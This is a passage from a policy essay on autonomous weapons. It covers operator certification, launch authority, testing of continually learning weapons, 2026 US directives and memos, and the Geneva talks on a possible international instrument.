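For certification, he would put one organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery centre, in charge of doctrine and training. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions that test how they handle complicated situations. This addresses the bulldozer problem, in which the staff assume the classifier can tell a bulldozer from a tank because nobody has told them otherwise.

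Deveraux would give divisions or higher headquarters the authority to release weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions release less controversial ones. He warns against reserving every launch for the most senior leaders, since a tactical weapon would then be available only for strategic purposes. He also wants policy to affirm that lawful planning by a trained and certified staff counts as appropriate human judgement.

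His restrictions would include a few general bans and a planning checklist. Staffs would have to specify flight paths, search areas, how long a weapon may operate without human contact, the permitted targets in each phase of the operation, and the reason for using an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications or a lack of air support.

Accountability covers what happens after a mistake, which Deveraux regards as inevitable. He proposes investigations by teams with technical expertise and a shared database of mishaps, like the one the US military keeps for aviation safety.

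The weak point is the claim that good planning is enough. A certified staff could complete the whole checklist using test results from before the enemy changed its methods, and the launch would still count as an exercise of appropriate judgement. It would help to add a checklist item requiring staff to find out when the weapon was last tested against the enemy's current methods. The mishap database could supply some of this information, but only if units learn of their mishaps, and a munition without a radio link cannot transmit data showing that it hit a harvester.

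### A weapon that keeps learning after approval

A weapon that changes its own software after testing has, in effect, no test record. A run of 299 trials without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate of the approved weights, but not on the failure rate after the weights are updated. Continual learning during a mission is the extreme case, because the weights may change between launch and attack.

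The simplest option is to freeze the model so that it doesn't change after testing. Every copy then behaves as it did in testing, and a commander can learn what to expect from it. But it will keep repeating a mistake until engineers replace the model, so the army depends on how quickly they notice and respond.

Engineers could also allow updates within fixed limits on the weapon's behaviour. The software might be free to learn a new route or radio frequency, but unable to add a type of target, enlarge the search area or lower the confidence it needs before attacking. Testers can check those limits separately from the part that learns. Limiting how far the weights may move is a weaker safeguard, since a tiny change can flip a decision that was already close. Behavioural limits work well for navigation and dealing with jamming. They don't help with a lorry that the enemy has just painted in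 stripes, because target recognition itself would have to change.

The remaining option is to repeat the tests and the legal review after each change. The Department of Defense directive already requires legal reviews of modifications, and tests to confirm that changes have not degraded critical safety features. But an army that updates its weapons every 48 hours would have to complete a trial about every ten minutes, day and night, to run 299 trials between updates. In practice it would rely on simulation and fewer live trials. Under the pre-approved limits that West and colleagues propose, the main decision would be which rules to set for updating, rather than whether to approve each update. Approving updates in advance seems reasonable for new pictures of a familiar tank, but much less so for a new class of target.

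The directive contains the same tension, because it calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram rapidly but also for new senior approval when the algorithms "substantially differ". It does not define how large a difference counts as substantial.

The Pentagon has recently favoured speed for systems that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo of 28 September 2026 told the armed services not to repeat a safety review of a system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Under the memo, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the system. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently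 unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that defence secretary Pete Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy of the memo.

Counting delay as a risk is sensible, since a base without a working defence may lose people while it waits for approval. The rule about repeat reviews is harder to apply. If an enemy starts flying drones that look like friendly ones, the defensive system's old safety review may no longer be reliable, even though the system itself has not changed.

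### US rules in 2026

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, and states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Such a doctrine describes how planners expect to work and does not approve any particular weapon. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply those guidelines. It also pays more attention to reducing civilian harm than the previous version did.

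On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to produce a new version of Directive 3000.09 and required a review of the directive every year after that. The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performance "under given conditions", and robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the conditions that designers intended. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, since testers cannot list all the conditions that designers did not intend. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days.

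The deadline for the new directive was 3 September. Just Security called the update "pending" in late July, and by 5 December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued it. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline without publicity, since the targeting doctrine also changed quietly. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth to object to a rushed revision. He feared friendly fire and civilian deaths, and warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the population of an allied country, hoping that the ally would then close its bases to US forces. Ordinary tests could easily overlook this motive. Testers would need to look for enemy attempts to redirect the weapon as well as attempts to escape it.

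Pressure for speed has grown since then. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth plans a new command for autonomous warfare, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review) explains that the project's leaders are to try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Faster testing could improve adaptation if it allows more frequent trials against current threats, but not if it is faster only because there are fewer trials.

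Congress may add its own rules, and a Senate committee has already approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such rules are usually passed as part of the annual defence bill, which the House had passed by mid-November but the Senate had not. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that the bill will expire if Congress doesn't finish it by 3 January 2027, and a new Congress will have to start again.

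### The Geneva agreement and the argument over new law

On 21 November 2026, countries belonging to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to two more years of work on autonomous weapons. The convention is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group will now develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop" instead. Because the convention works by consensus, a few objectors have great influence.

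*Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published during the conference, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Existing law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The ICRC argues that people will have difficulty obeying these rules if they have difficulty predicting and limiting a weapon's effects. It therefore wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. After the conference, it pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN vote in October.

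The United States argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that a careful military can comply with it. In a 2018 paper that Deveraux quotes, the American delegation to the UN gave the example of an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. Everything inside the complex is a military objective, so using the weapon there is much like shelling it with artillery, which is lawful. On this view, a weapon's legality depends on where and how people use it, and banning a whole category would forbid some legitimate uses.

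The example is persuasive for a headquarters, where it hardly matters which building the weapon selects, but it doesn't settle the case of the farming valley, where the weapon's selection determines who dies. In the valley, the argument for existing law depends on national reviews strict enough to stop a commander from sending a weapon into conditions nobody has tested. The United States has such a review on paper, but outsiders can see very little of how it works, and even less of Russia's.

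The Red Cross proposal would cover every weapon that recognises targets if "unpredictable" meant that an enemy might find a way to make the weapon fail. The expert group would therefore need a narrower meaning, tied to a particular use. A weapon that uses a frozen model to find and attack warships for ten minutes in a closed stretch of sea could count as predictable even if a decoy might fool it, because its users know roughly what it could hit by mistake. If a weapon learned new kinds of target during its mission, its users would have no way of knowing what it might attack, so it could not count as predictable.
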